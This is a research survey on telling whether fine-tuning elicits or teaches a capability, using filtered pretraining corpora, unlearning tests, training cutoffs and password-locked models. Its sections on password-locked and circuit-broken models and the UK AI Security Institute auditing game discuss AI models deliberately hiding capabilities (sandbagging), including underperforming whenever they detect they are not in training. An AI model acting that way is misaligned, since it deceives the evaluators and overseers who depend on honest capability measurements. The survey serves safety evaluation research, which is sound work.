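Datasets of invented people or generated problems give researchers close control over what a model learns, but many of the resulting models are trained on nothing else. Researchers can avoid this by deleting one subject from a corpus of ordinary text and comparing a model trained on the filtered corpus with one trained on the full corpus. Both models must train on the same number of tokens, because a model trained on less text would probably be worse at everything. The filtered model therefore usually trains on some of the remaining text more than once.

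After comparing the filtered and unfiltered models, researchers can fine-tune the filtered model on the missing subject and record how much data or how many steps it needs to catch up. Eliciting what a model already knows should usually take less training than teaching it something new, so the amount of training needed seems like a natural way to tell them apart.

### A large model with one subject missing

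O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text on biology with possible weapons uses, trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers, reference works and examples of instructions. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

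A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subject, and 6,178 remained as keywords after some pruning. The filter had up to two stages. The first flagged every document that contained at least two of the keywords. In the second, a small classifier that the researchers trained on labelled documents decided which flagged documents to delete.

The strictest filter skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the final part. Another version used the classifier only in the final part, which reduced deletions there to 4.96%. Building and running the filters took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

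O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on four-option multiple-choice questions. They also gave the same kind of question without showing the options, and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability as a continuation.

| Model | Removed subject, options shown | Removed subject, options hidden | General knowledge | Last word of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
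| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% |
| Keywords, with the classifier in the final part | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% |

Guessing would give 25% in the first two columns, so the filtered models did no better than chance, or barely better, when they were not shown the options. Two other combinations of the filters gave similar results. General knowledge hardly changed. One filtered model improved by 7 points at predicting the last word of a passage, which has no obvious connection to the removed subject. Twins can evidently differ for reasons other than the filtering. The drop on the removed subject is more convincing because it appeared in all four filtered models.

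The twin's knowledge was modest, however. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored 50% on the original version of the benchmark, which left a fairly narrow gap between its score and the score expected from guessing.

That original version also overstates what models know. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the options without the questions, all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions. In the table, the scores with options shown exclude those 405 questions. The model with the strictest filter scored 49% on them, almost twice the guessing rate, so a tester who used the whole benchmark could easily have concluded that much of the knowledge had survived. Some shortcuts probably remain in the other questions, since the filtered models still did about 10 points better when they could see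 the options.

### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The filter might have deleted many exam questions along with the subject, leaving the model less familiar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning a filtered model and its unfiltered twin on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keywords flagged. The filtered model's score on the removed subject rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the twin's from 43.6% to 45.6%. Practice with questions on other subjects should elicit stored knowledge, but the gap between the two models barely changed.

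The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the removed subject, but it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

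Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than computation. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the filtered model even more ignorant. They had a language model rewrite the scientific papers to contain false information, and added the results to the last part of pretraining. Training on these documents often raised the model's test score instead. Because false papers should not teach true facts, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology writing made the model better at exploiting hints in the questions. This matters for measuring relearning, because a filtered model can improve on a test of the missing subject without having learned the missing facts.

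Filtering also left the models able to use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of scientific papers and had a language model write a question about each. The filtered models lacked particular facts, but they answered well when the prompt included the abstract. "Lacks the knowledge" is therefore accurate only for tests that don't supply the information, and a model with a search tool might pass even those.

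Removing a domain may also work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without such knowledge.

### Filtering words instead of documents

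In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the pretraining data rather than whole documents. A web page about farming may contain two sentences on infections, and a document-level filter must either keep those sentences or discard the page. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical content while preserving biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

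Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. They tried two ways of using its labels. The milder version lets the model read medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. The stricter version replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model cannot learn their meaning from context either.

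Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders, this was less than 1/7,000 of the computing power used in its own training. When whole documents were removed instead, it was about 1/30.

These fractions are easier to picture as model sizes. Larger models in the experiment also trained on proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A fraction of 1/30 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by √30), and 1/7,000 to one with about 20 million. The latter is smaller than the smallest model in the series, so the 1/7,000 figure apparently relies on extrapolation. Document filtering still clearly left the model with considerable medical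 ability, since it could handle medical text about as well as a smaller model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

On two multiple-choice medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities were largely unaffected, apart from a slight drop in biology for the token-filtered models. When asked open questions, the filtered models used medical terms but seldom correctly; one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

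A linear probe distinguished medical tokens from other text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but it had more trouble telling neurology from infectious diseases. Rathi and Radford think the models mainly separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, detecting a passage's topic with a probe is weak evidence that the model knows the topic, which is another reason to probe for specific facts.

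### What relearning cost measures

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make a removed subject harder to relearn. They too chose medicine, deleting the most medical fifth of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted documents, lowering the probability the model assigned to that text.

They defined relearning cost as the number of tokens from medical papers that a model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict such papers as well as its unfiltered twin. The table gives this number in millions.

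| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression | Increase from suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

Suppression raised the cost at every model size, and by a factor of more than 20 in the largest model. It did limited damage to general abilities and somewhat more to biology. Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model to keep its general performance comparable, so the results in the last row were not produced in exactly the same way as the others.

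Every model caught up with its twin after very few tokens. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. With filtering alone, that model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A model can hardly have learned the knowledge lost when the filter removed a fifth of the corpus from so few papers.

This is probably because the twin had not been fine-tuned on medical papers, so the filtered model could catch up partly by learning their style, layout and common phrases. Fine-tuning the twin on the same papers would make a fairer comparison. Results on medical questions support this explanation, as the suppressed models remained worse than the filtered ones throughout a longer period of fine-tuning, well after both had matched the twin at predicting papers.

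The largest filtered model caught up after very little training, which is a serious problem for a tester trying to recognize elicitation. Such a quick recovery would normally suggest that the model had the knowledge all along, but most of the relevant text had been removed from its corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were tested on questions, gave nearly the opposite impression. The amount of training needed to relearn a domain means little unless the researcher also states which measure of performance has to recover.

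A model that needs many fine-tuning tokens to catch up may lack knowledge, or its earlier training may have made the subject harder to learn. The filtered and suppressed models got their ordinary training from the same filtered corpus, but the suppressed model needed 20 times as many tokens. Suppression therefore seems to make the subject harder to learn, beyond any knowledge it removes. Poor performance before fine-tuning also did not predict how many tokens a model would need. An unlearning method that Glarou and Jaggi applied after pretraining made the largest model worse at medical questions than suppression did, but that model then needed only 0.15 million tokens to catch up.

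Suppression also makes it less clear what the model could already know, because the model does train on the deleted documents, though in reverse. In one experiment with the smallest model, suppression made relearning harder even when Glarou and Jaggi left the medical documents in the corpus. A model trained on an ordinarily filtered corpus is a better stand-in for one that never trained on the subject.

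Even with ordinary filtering, the training needed to relearn a removed domain varies between experiments. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning took almost nine times as much training after replacing medical tokens as after deleting medical documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering tokens only doubled the training needed. The two teams used models of different sizes and removed different shares of the text.

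### Text that the filter misses

All of these comparisons assume that the filter removed what it was meant to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' keywords caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but the main part of their corpus contained about 410 million documents. If 1% of those were relevant, a filter that caught 98% of them would miss about 82,000. The true number could be higher, because the labelled set consisted largely of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and the keywords may work less well on forum posts or transcripts.

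Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering by deliberately flipping some of their classifier's labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering more aggressively can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text. The model then does somewhat worse in general, which makes it less similar to the model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

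Models can learn a surprising amount from very little text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which could be prompted to produce some basic French even though its training documents were in English and only occasionally quoted a French sentence. Filtering became more effective as their own models grew, but they warn that the trend might reverse at larger sizes, when a model may be able to learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

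A model may also work out part of a missing subject from text the filter correctly kept. This is hard to study in medicine, where nobody can list everything that bears on a diagnosis. It is easier in grammar, because linguists can specify a construction precisely, delete every sentence that contains it, and test whether the model still learns the rule.

### Learning a deleted construction from related ones

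Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, built 15 filters for English grammar and applied each to a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million tokens. One filter deletes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "a sketch of lights". They then tested whether a model trained on the filtered corpus assigned a higher probability to "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" than to the same sentence with "don't". The nearby plural "lights" could lead the model to prefer the wrong verb.

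Patil and colleagues found that deleting direct examples of a construction had little effect on the models' judgments across the 15 filters. In their worked example, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 74.2%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing. The model had never seen a phrase like "a sketch of lights" as a subject, but it had seen such phrases as objects, and it had seen simple subjects that agreed with their verbs. Together, these examples, which linguists call indirect evidence, are enough to infer the agreement rule.

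Sentences missed during removal could explain such a result, so Misra and Mahowald tested for them in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024). They studied the odd but acceptable pattern in "a beautiful five days", where a singular article comes before a plural noun. It occurred 2,448 times in a corpus of 100 million words, about once in 5,000 utterances. The model got a test item right if it preferred the correct phrase to four altered versions, which had words missing or in the wrong order.

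Accuracy was about 70% with the full corpus and 47% after the researchers deleted all the examples they had detected. They calculated chance as 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips, but a model that scored the five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time. Accuracy after the deletion was still well above both figures.

To test whether missed examples were responsible, Misra and Mahowald assumed that their search had overlooked 300, far more than their checks suggested. They simulated a leak of that size with a word order English does not have, as in "a five beautiful days". If 300 stray examples were enough for the models to learn a pattern, they should have learned this one, but they hardly improved on it.

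Further deletions showed that this knowledge came from related phrases and sentences that also treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way". When these were removed too, the models assigned the unseen pattern a considerably lower probability. Deleting a large amount of unrelated text did not have the same effect. The related phrases mattered less when the corpus still contained direct examples of the pattern.

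Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related constructions might help. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead looked for them with influence functions, which estimate how much a model's preferences would change if one training sentence got slightly more weight. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 types of construction, they deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that the filter would have kept, then trained new models from scratch.

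For every construction, deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. One test requires the model to choose "themselves" over "itself" in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a similar subject and the same pronoun but no relative clause.

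For the five constructions common enough to compare, deleting these indirect examples did more damage than deleting 60,000 direct ones. This comparison favours the indirect examples because Dai and colleagues chose them for their influence and chose the direct ones at random. They also did not check by hand whether some of the "indirect" sentences were direct examples that the filter had missed.

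*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) describes an experiment with invented words. The models learned how to use a new word from direct examples but not from indirect ones, according to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than the earlier grammar experiments used, and found that deletion had much larger effects. In their two largest training runs, accuracy fell to about chance or lower for three of the four construction types they tested. With the largest corpus, for example, it fell from 86% to 54% for words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative.

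These results may differ from Patil and colleagues' mostly because of the filters. Patil and colleagues deleted these words in one setting at a time, for example after "only", and left them in others. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to remove the whole phenomenon, which left less related text to learn from. Broad filters therefore seem to give a more reliable ground truth than narrow ones.

### Facts that survive deletion

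Sindlinger and colleagues tested how easily facts can be deleted from a corpus, using a model trained on Wikipedia. Facts might seem easier to delete than rules, since a sentence either states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland or it doesn't. They considered 3,221 facts whose two names, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland", appeared together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings, usually among dozens of candidates.

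Researchers took the facts that a model knew and deleted every sentence they could find in its pretraining corpus that mentioned both names in a fact. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names if that name was not very common, then trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

This small change in the overall score hides two larger ones. The original model knew about 660 of the facts, and the new model lost 261 of them, or roughly 40%. It also got some facts right that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that deleting sentences about Warsaw can make the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" to questions about other capitals, so that it now answers "Prague" for the Czech Republic.

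Even so, the model still answered correctly about 400 facts. The filter probably missed some sentences that used an unusual form of a name. The model may also have guessed some answers from related facts or from which answers are common. If fine-tuning then improved the model's answers about these facts, researchers who relied on the filter alone could mistake the improvement for new learning, even though the model could already give the right answers. They can avoid this mistake by testing the filtered model on each fact before fine-tuning.

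## Capabilities learned and then suppressed

Filtering a corpus gives researchers models that should lack some knowledge. To check a test of whether fine-tuning elicits a capability or teaches it, they also need models that certainly have the capability but do not show it. With only one kind of model, a test could be right every time by giving the same result for every fine-tuning gain, such as "new learning" when every model lacked the capability. Both kinds should also score about the same before fine-tuning, or the test could separate them by their scores alone.

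### Password-locked models

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models, which imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. They tested four tasks: solving programming problems, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, while the models they imitated had 1 billion in most cases.

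The password was an ordinary sentence with no information about the task, so it could not supply the capability. The researchers fine-tuned each model without the password and measured how much this closed the gap between its scores with and without the password.

On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred demonstrations. A multiple-choice answer is easy to memorize and contains little information (at most two bits for one letter out of four), whereas a worked solution shows the model in detail what kind of answer to give.

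The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama but often stayed far below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations were used. A tester without the password could easily have mistaken this lower score for the model's limit. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

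Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in others. In mathematics this worked almost perfectly, and it often worked even when each subject had its own password. A few solved geometry problems can hardly teach a model algebra, so recovery across subjects is better evidence of elicitation than a gain on the demonstrated subject alone.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes, where the locked model sometimes gave a good answer by default. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it rarely produced a right answer to reward. If a model solves one problem in 1,000, a round of 640 attempts has less than a 50% chance of including any success. Starting with a few demonstrations of intermediate quality often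 helped.

These failures are useful because researchers can use the password to recognize them as failures. Without it, they could reasonably have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics.

### Models that are harder to unlock

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues added a more resistant kind of model, made by circuit-breaking. A circuit-broken model starts as a password-locked one, and further training then makes its internal activations, as well as its words, differ when the password is absent (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026).

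Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the actual capability of both kinds of model, but steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden capability of the circuit-broken model. They recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, although combining techniques seemed to help.

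*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a newer form of steering matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method also recovered programming ability in three models specialized for code. Its assumptions still do not hold for circuit-broken models. Steering's earlier failure was therefore partly due to the technique available at the time, and the same could be true whenever a tester fails to find a capability in an ordinary model.

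### A hidden capability beside a missing one

These experiments measured how well a method recovers a capability that researchers know is there. Testers usually have to find out whether a model has a hidden capability at all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute based on this problem. One team prepared five models, some of which hid capabilities, and another team had to identify which ones did.

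Two of the models, Cedar and Yew, performed like an 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only Cedar had suppressed capabilities. Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama that imitated the smaller model unless it was given a password. Yew was the smaller model itself, padded with layers that did nothing so that it appeared larger.

Before the investigators could train the models, they estimated a 25% probability that Cedar was hiding capabilities and a 95% probability that Yew was. They had expected Yew to perform better given its apparent size, and they found its mistakes suspicious. The rules of the game probably encouraged them to exaggerate their probabilities, but they also wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

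Linear probes for deception did better, giving Cedar consistently higher scores than an undisguised copy of the small Llama. But they also reacted to an honest model that the other team had trained to overuse double negatives, and the investigators did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the investigators could fine-tune the models. For each task they tried, they trained on one correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and they raised their estimate for it to 96%. They ran out of time before training Yew, so they left its estimate at 95%. Later analysis suggested that training Yew would probably have cleared that model on most tasks.

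One demonstration of a task restored the performance that the two models were hiding, but it also improved some honest models. An honest model called Baobab gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the undisguised small Llama gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. A gain of this size after one example therefore can't show that a model was deliberately hiding ability. The honest models' smaller gains may still have been elicitation, since honest models also fail to use everything they know.

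In tic-tac-toe, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves from the demonstration. The models learned this from a single example, so a tester who looked only at the amount of data would mistake new learning for elicitation.

The contest also suggested that a password may not reveal a model's full ability. A model called Oak, which hid its skill at hacking challenges, scored 13 points higher with its password and about 35 points higher after training on one demonstration. Some of the extra gain may be new learning, or the password may have left some of Oak's existing skill unused. The 13-point gain is therefore only a lower bound on the skill that was hidden.

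It is even harder to verify that a capability is missing. Taylor and colleagues did not let the honest models fall more than five points below the models they came from, because they had no reliable way to check whether a weakened model had lost an ability or was hiding it. Using a model that had always been weak, as they did with Yew, avoids this problem.

### Facts that return without being taught

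Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. If the model then fails questions about the subject, it may have lost the information or may only have stopped giving it. Retraining it on the same facts cannot show which happened, because even a model that had lost them could learn them again. Relearning them quickly suggests that the model still had them, but judging what counts as quick requires a comparison with a model that never knew them.

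Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this difficulty by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. The facts must be independent, so that knowing some does not help in guessing the rest. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help a model guess when Pac-Man came out.

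Each dataset had five groups of 157 facts. The researchers applied unlearning to all five groups, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth with four-option questions. A model that was guessing would get about 39 of the 157 questions right. If it got 94 right, or 60%, the result would be about ten standard deviations above chance. Retraining may have taught the model how to answer such questions, or reversed a general tendency to answer them wrongly. Neither would supply specific facts, such as the year Pac-Man came out, so that information must have been in the weights before retraining.

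Deeb and Roger also state their criterion mathematically. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is completely gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In other words, somebody who could inspect the new weights would be no better at predicting the answer than somebody who could not. High accuracy on the fifth group rules this out.

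They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The facts from pretraining concerned twentieth-century events, ordinary exam subjects, and hazardous topics in biology and computer security. Their measure was the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets of facts, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. This somewhat overstates how much of the information remained, because correct guesses count too. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%, but a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting that 25% from both scores, the unlearned model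 would have kept 37 of the original 45 points, or 82%.

The argument depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented birthdays, split into five groups. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, trained it on four groups, and tested it on the fifth. Its best score across all the settings they tried was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

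They had no such control for the real facts, because every model they could use had already been trained on text about them. General knowledge might help a model guess some historical dates, although the options were often only a few years apart. A model pretrained on data with the subject filtered out would be a good control. When O'Brien and colleagues trained such a model on questions about other subjects, its score on the removed subject rose by only about two points.

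The invented birthdays also produced an exception. Deeb and Roger had to teach them to the model by fine-tuning before removing them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was then below 35%, which is little better than guessing if the model knew nearly all the dates before unlearning.

In an earlier version of the experiment, these birthdays did return. Its dataset accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, which the researchers noticed after a reviewer asked about duplicates. Correcting the mistake reversed the result. It is not obvious why a few duplicates mattered so much, but the reversal shows that a test of this kind can be sensitive to small errors in its data.

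Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. If so, experiments that plant facts by fine-tuning will make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge learned in pretraining.

A negative result is hard to interpret, because if the model hid each fact separately, retraining on some of them might not restore the others. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays using one half of its layers. They then suppressed some of the birthdays by changing only the other half, while training the model to keep answering correctly about the rest. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of these brought accuracy on the other suppressed birthdays back to 83%. Retraining therefore still recovered hidden facts when the model had to distinguish between people, though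 it might fail against more thorough hiding.

The test also works much better for facts than for skills. A researcher can divide birthdays into independent groups, but practice with one part of programming is likely to help with the rest.

### Fictional authors

Another way to test unlearning is to compare the model with one that never learned the facts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made this practical in *TOFU* by inventing 200 authors and having GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on all 200 authors, then tried to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. They fine-tuned a reference copy on only the remaining authors. If unlearning succeeds, the first copy should behave like the reference.

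They compared the two using a quantity called the truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer, reworded)

A model that has learned an author's genre should give the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong ones, so its ratio will be low. A model that was never trained on the author should favor the right answer less. Maini and colleagues calculated the ratio for every question about the removed authors and used a statistical test to compare the two models' results. A low p-value means the test found a clear difference, while a high one means only that it didn't, which is more likely when there are few questions.

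All four methods did badly. None raised the p-value above 0.01 when removing two authors from Llama-2. When the methods removed more authors, some models passed the test, but only after losing so much general ability that they were useless, and some wrote gibberish.

Later methods have done better on the original test. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) report that a method they had developed removed 20 authors from three multilingual models, with p-values between 0.22 and 0.32. The models kept most of their other abilities. But a Llama 3 model that passed in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi failed when the questions were in Hindi written in Devanagari.

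This suggests that the facts were still accessible in one script but not the other. But the test detects any difference from the reference model, so damage to the model's Hindi could also cause a failure. Asking the model for the facts directly and comparing its accuracy with the reference model's would help separate these explanations.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, used the fictional authors to test the measures. They trained 30 models on facts about these authors and 30 on similar text without the facts, varying the format and wording, and calculated how often each measure ranked a model with the facts above one without them. They then retrained unlearned models on the removed facts and compared their progress with that of the reference model, which was being trained on the facts for the first time.

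| Measure of remaining knowledge | Separating models with and without the facts | Holding up under retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Extraction strength (how little of the answer the model needs to complete it) | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |

In the middle column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the last column, a model gets 1 if it improves no faster than the reference and 0.5 if it improves twice as fast. Only models that had forgotten the facts according to the measure were retrained. The truth ratio was the best measure of whether a model had ever learned the facts, but many unlearned models that passed it relearned them suspiciously quickly. The probability of a reworded answer had almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

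Word overlap is a poor measure partly because a model can score above zero without having learned the material. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2 scored 0.36 on questions about the authors before it was trained on anything about them, probably by repeating words from the questions, and 0.98 afterwards. Without that baseline, someone could mistake a score of 0.36 for leftover knowledge.

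Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested which kind of retraining restores forgotten facts. They made a model forget the names of ten fictional authors, so it could no longer answer questions such as who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They then retrained it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions asking for other authors' names.

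The questions about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names. With one method, at a certain stage of unlearning, training on facts about the same authors restored no names, while training on name questions about other authors restored some after a few steps. This is surprising because the facts about the same authors included the forgotten names, as in a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The questions about other authors did not include them, so the forgotten names must have come from the model, as Deeb and Roger argue.

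The unlearning seems to have blocked a way of answering a particular type of question, and training on that type removed the block. A tester who retrained the model only on the same authors could wrongly conclude that the names were gone. When Yoon and colleagues used more varied wordings in the unlearning, retraining brought back much less of the information. That could mean that the unlearning had removed more of it or had suppressed it more thoroughly.

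### Whether artificial suppression is too shallow

All of these models hide capabilities because researchers trained them to. A short period of such training may change only the model's behaviour and leave the capability intact, so almost any further training might bring back the good answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence for this. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on the weak model's answers slightly improved it, although those answers were no better than the ones it was already giving. They also note that they had trained their models to be especially good at the hidden tasks, which may have made the good answers easier to recover.

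One experiment tested whether locked capabilities are easy to recover only because they were suppressed late, by locking some models from the start of training instead of afterwards. The models were small, with 18 million parameters, and learned to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had first learned the functions normally. The amount was still small, so late suppression explains only part of why recovery is easy, at least in this simple task.

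Deeb and Roger's results are also evidence against this objection. The suppression in their main experiments was artificial, but the model had learned the facts in ordinary pretraining, and the facts returned even though nobody had prepared the model for recovery. Their experiment with invented birthdays suggests that artificial conditions can even make recovery harder when the facts come from fine-tuning.

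Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that decided for itself to underperform might have to reason about when and how to do so, which would give investigators more to find. But it might also behave well whenever it recognized training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Demonstrations of other tasks did not bring back Oak's hacking skill, which shows that selective hiding can already limit recovery.

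None of these replies covers knowledge that a model has never been able to use. A password-locked model could once produce good answers, and fine-tuning only has to restore that ability. Allen-Zhu and Li's model, trained on one fixed biography per person, mostly had no way to get from a name to a fact, and fine-tuning did not give it one. An elicitation test that works on password-locked models could therefore still fail on that model.

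Planted biographies could provide a stricter test. Researchers could include several varied biographies of each person in one group, include a single fixed biography of each person in a second group, and leave a third group out of the corpus. They would then suppress the model's answers about the first group. The model would do badly on questions about all three groups, but the researchers would know which facts they had suppressed, which the model had stored but could not extract, and which it had never seen.

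## Training cutoffs: models that could not have read about later events

Researchers can also use dates to establish what a model has never learned. Some compare an existing model's performance on material from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its corpus should contain no text. Others choose a cutoff and train a new model only on older text.

### One model on both sides of its cutoff

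In *Task Contamination* (2024), Li and Flanigan made the first kind of comparison with 12 models released between 2020 and 2023, including several versions of GPT-3. They suspected that models that seemed to do a task without practice had seen worked examples of it in training. They paired each model with 16 classification datasets, for a total of 192 combinations. In 136 of these, the dataset came out before the developers collected the model's training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards.

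Li and Flanigan counted how often a model beat a rule that always gives the most common answer. Models did so significantly more often on older datasets. On newer datasets with no sign of contamination, they rarely beat the rule by a statistically significant margin. Some of the models' apparent ability to do new tasks from instructions alone therefore probably came from training on examples of those tasks.

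The newer datasets might have been harder. To reduce this risk, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models. They also checked that the accuracy of fine-tuned models on the remaining datasets was unrelated to the year of release (R² = 0.001). This is a reasonable control, although two tasks that are equally easy after fine-tuning may not be equally easy without it. The 192 combinations are also weaker evidence than 192 independent results would be, because they reuse the same 16 datasets and five of the models belong to the GPT-3 series.

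Cutoff dates can also be unreliable. The FOMC dataset came out after OpenAI had collected the training data for its GPT-3 models, but later versions of those models did notably well on it. The dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 on the task before publishing, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those inputs to update its models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's effective cutoff can differ from the one its developer reports.

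The items in a more recent comparison are more alike, because each is the same question about a different year. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary models a list of three consecutive US presidents and the years they took office, and had them supply the next name. A Llama model and a Qwen model each got all five elections before their cutoffs right and missed the 2024 election. Of four earlier elections, one version of GPT-2 got three right and another got all four, but neither got 2020 or 2024 right.

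That makes only six predictions about later elections, and these may be easier than the earlier ones. The right answer for 2024 was, unusually, a former president whose name was already on the list. Testing a single model can't show how it would have answered the later questions if it had read about the events, but training models with different cutoffs makes that comparison possible.

### Models with a chosen cutoff

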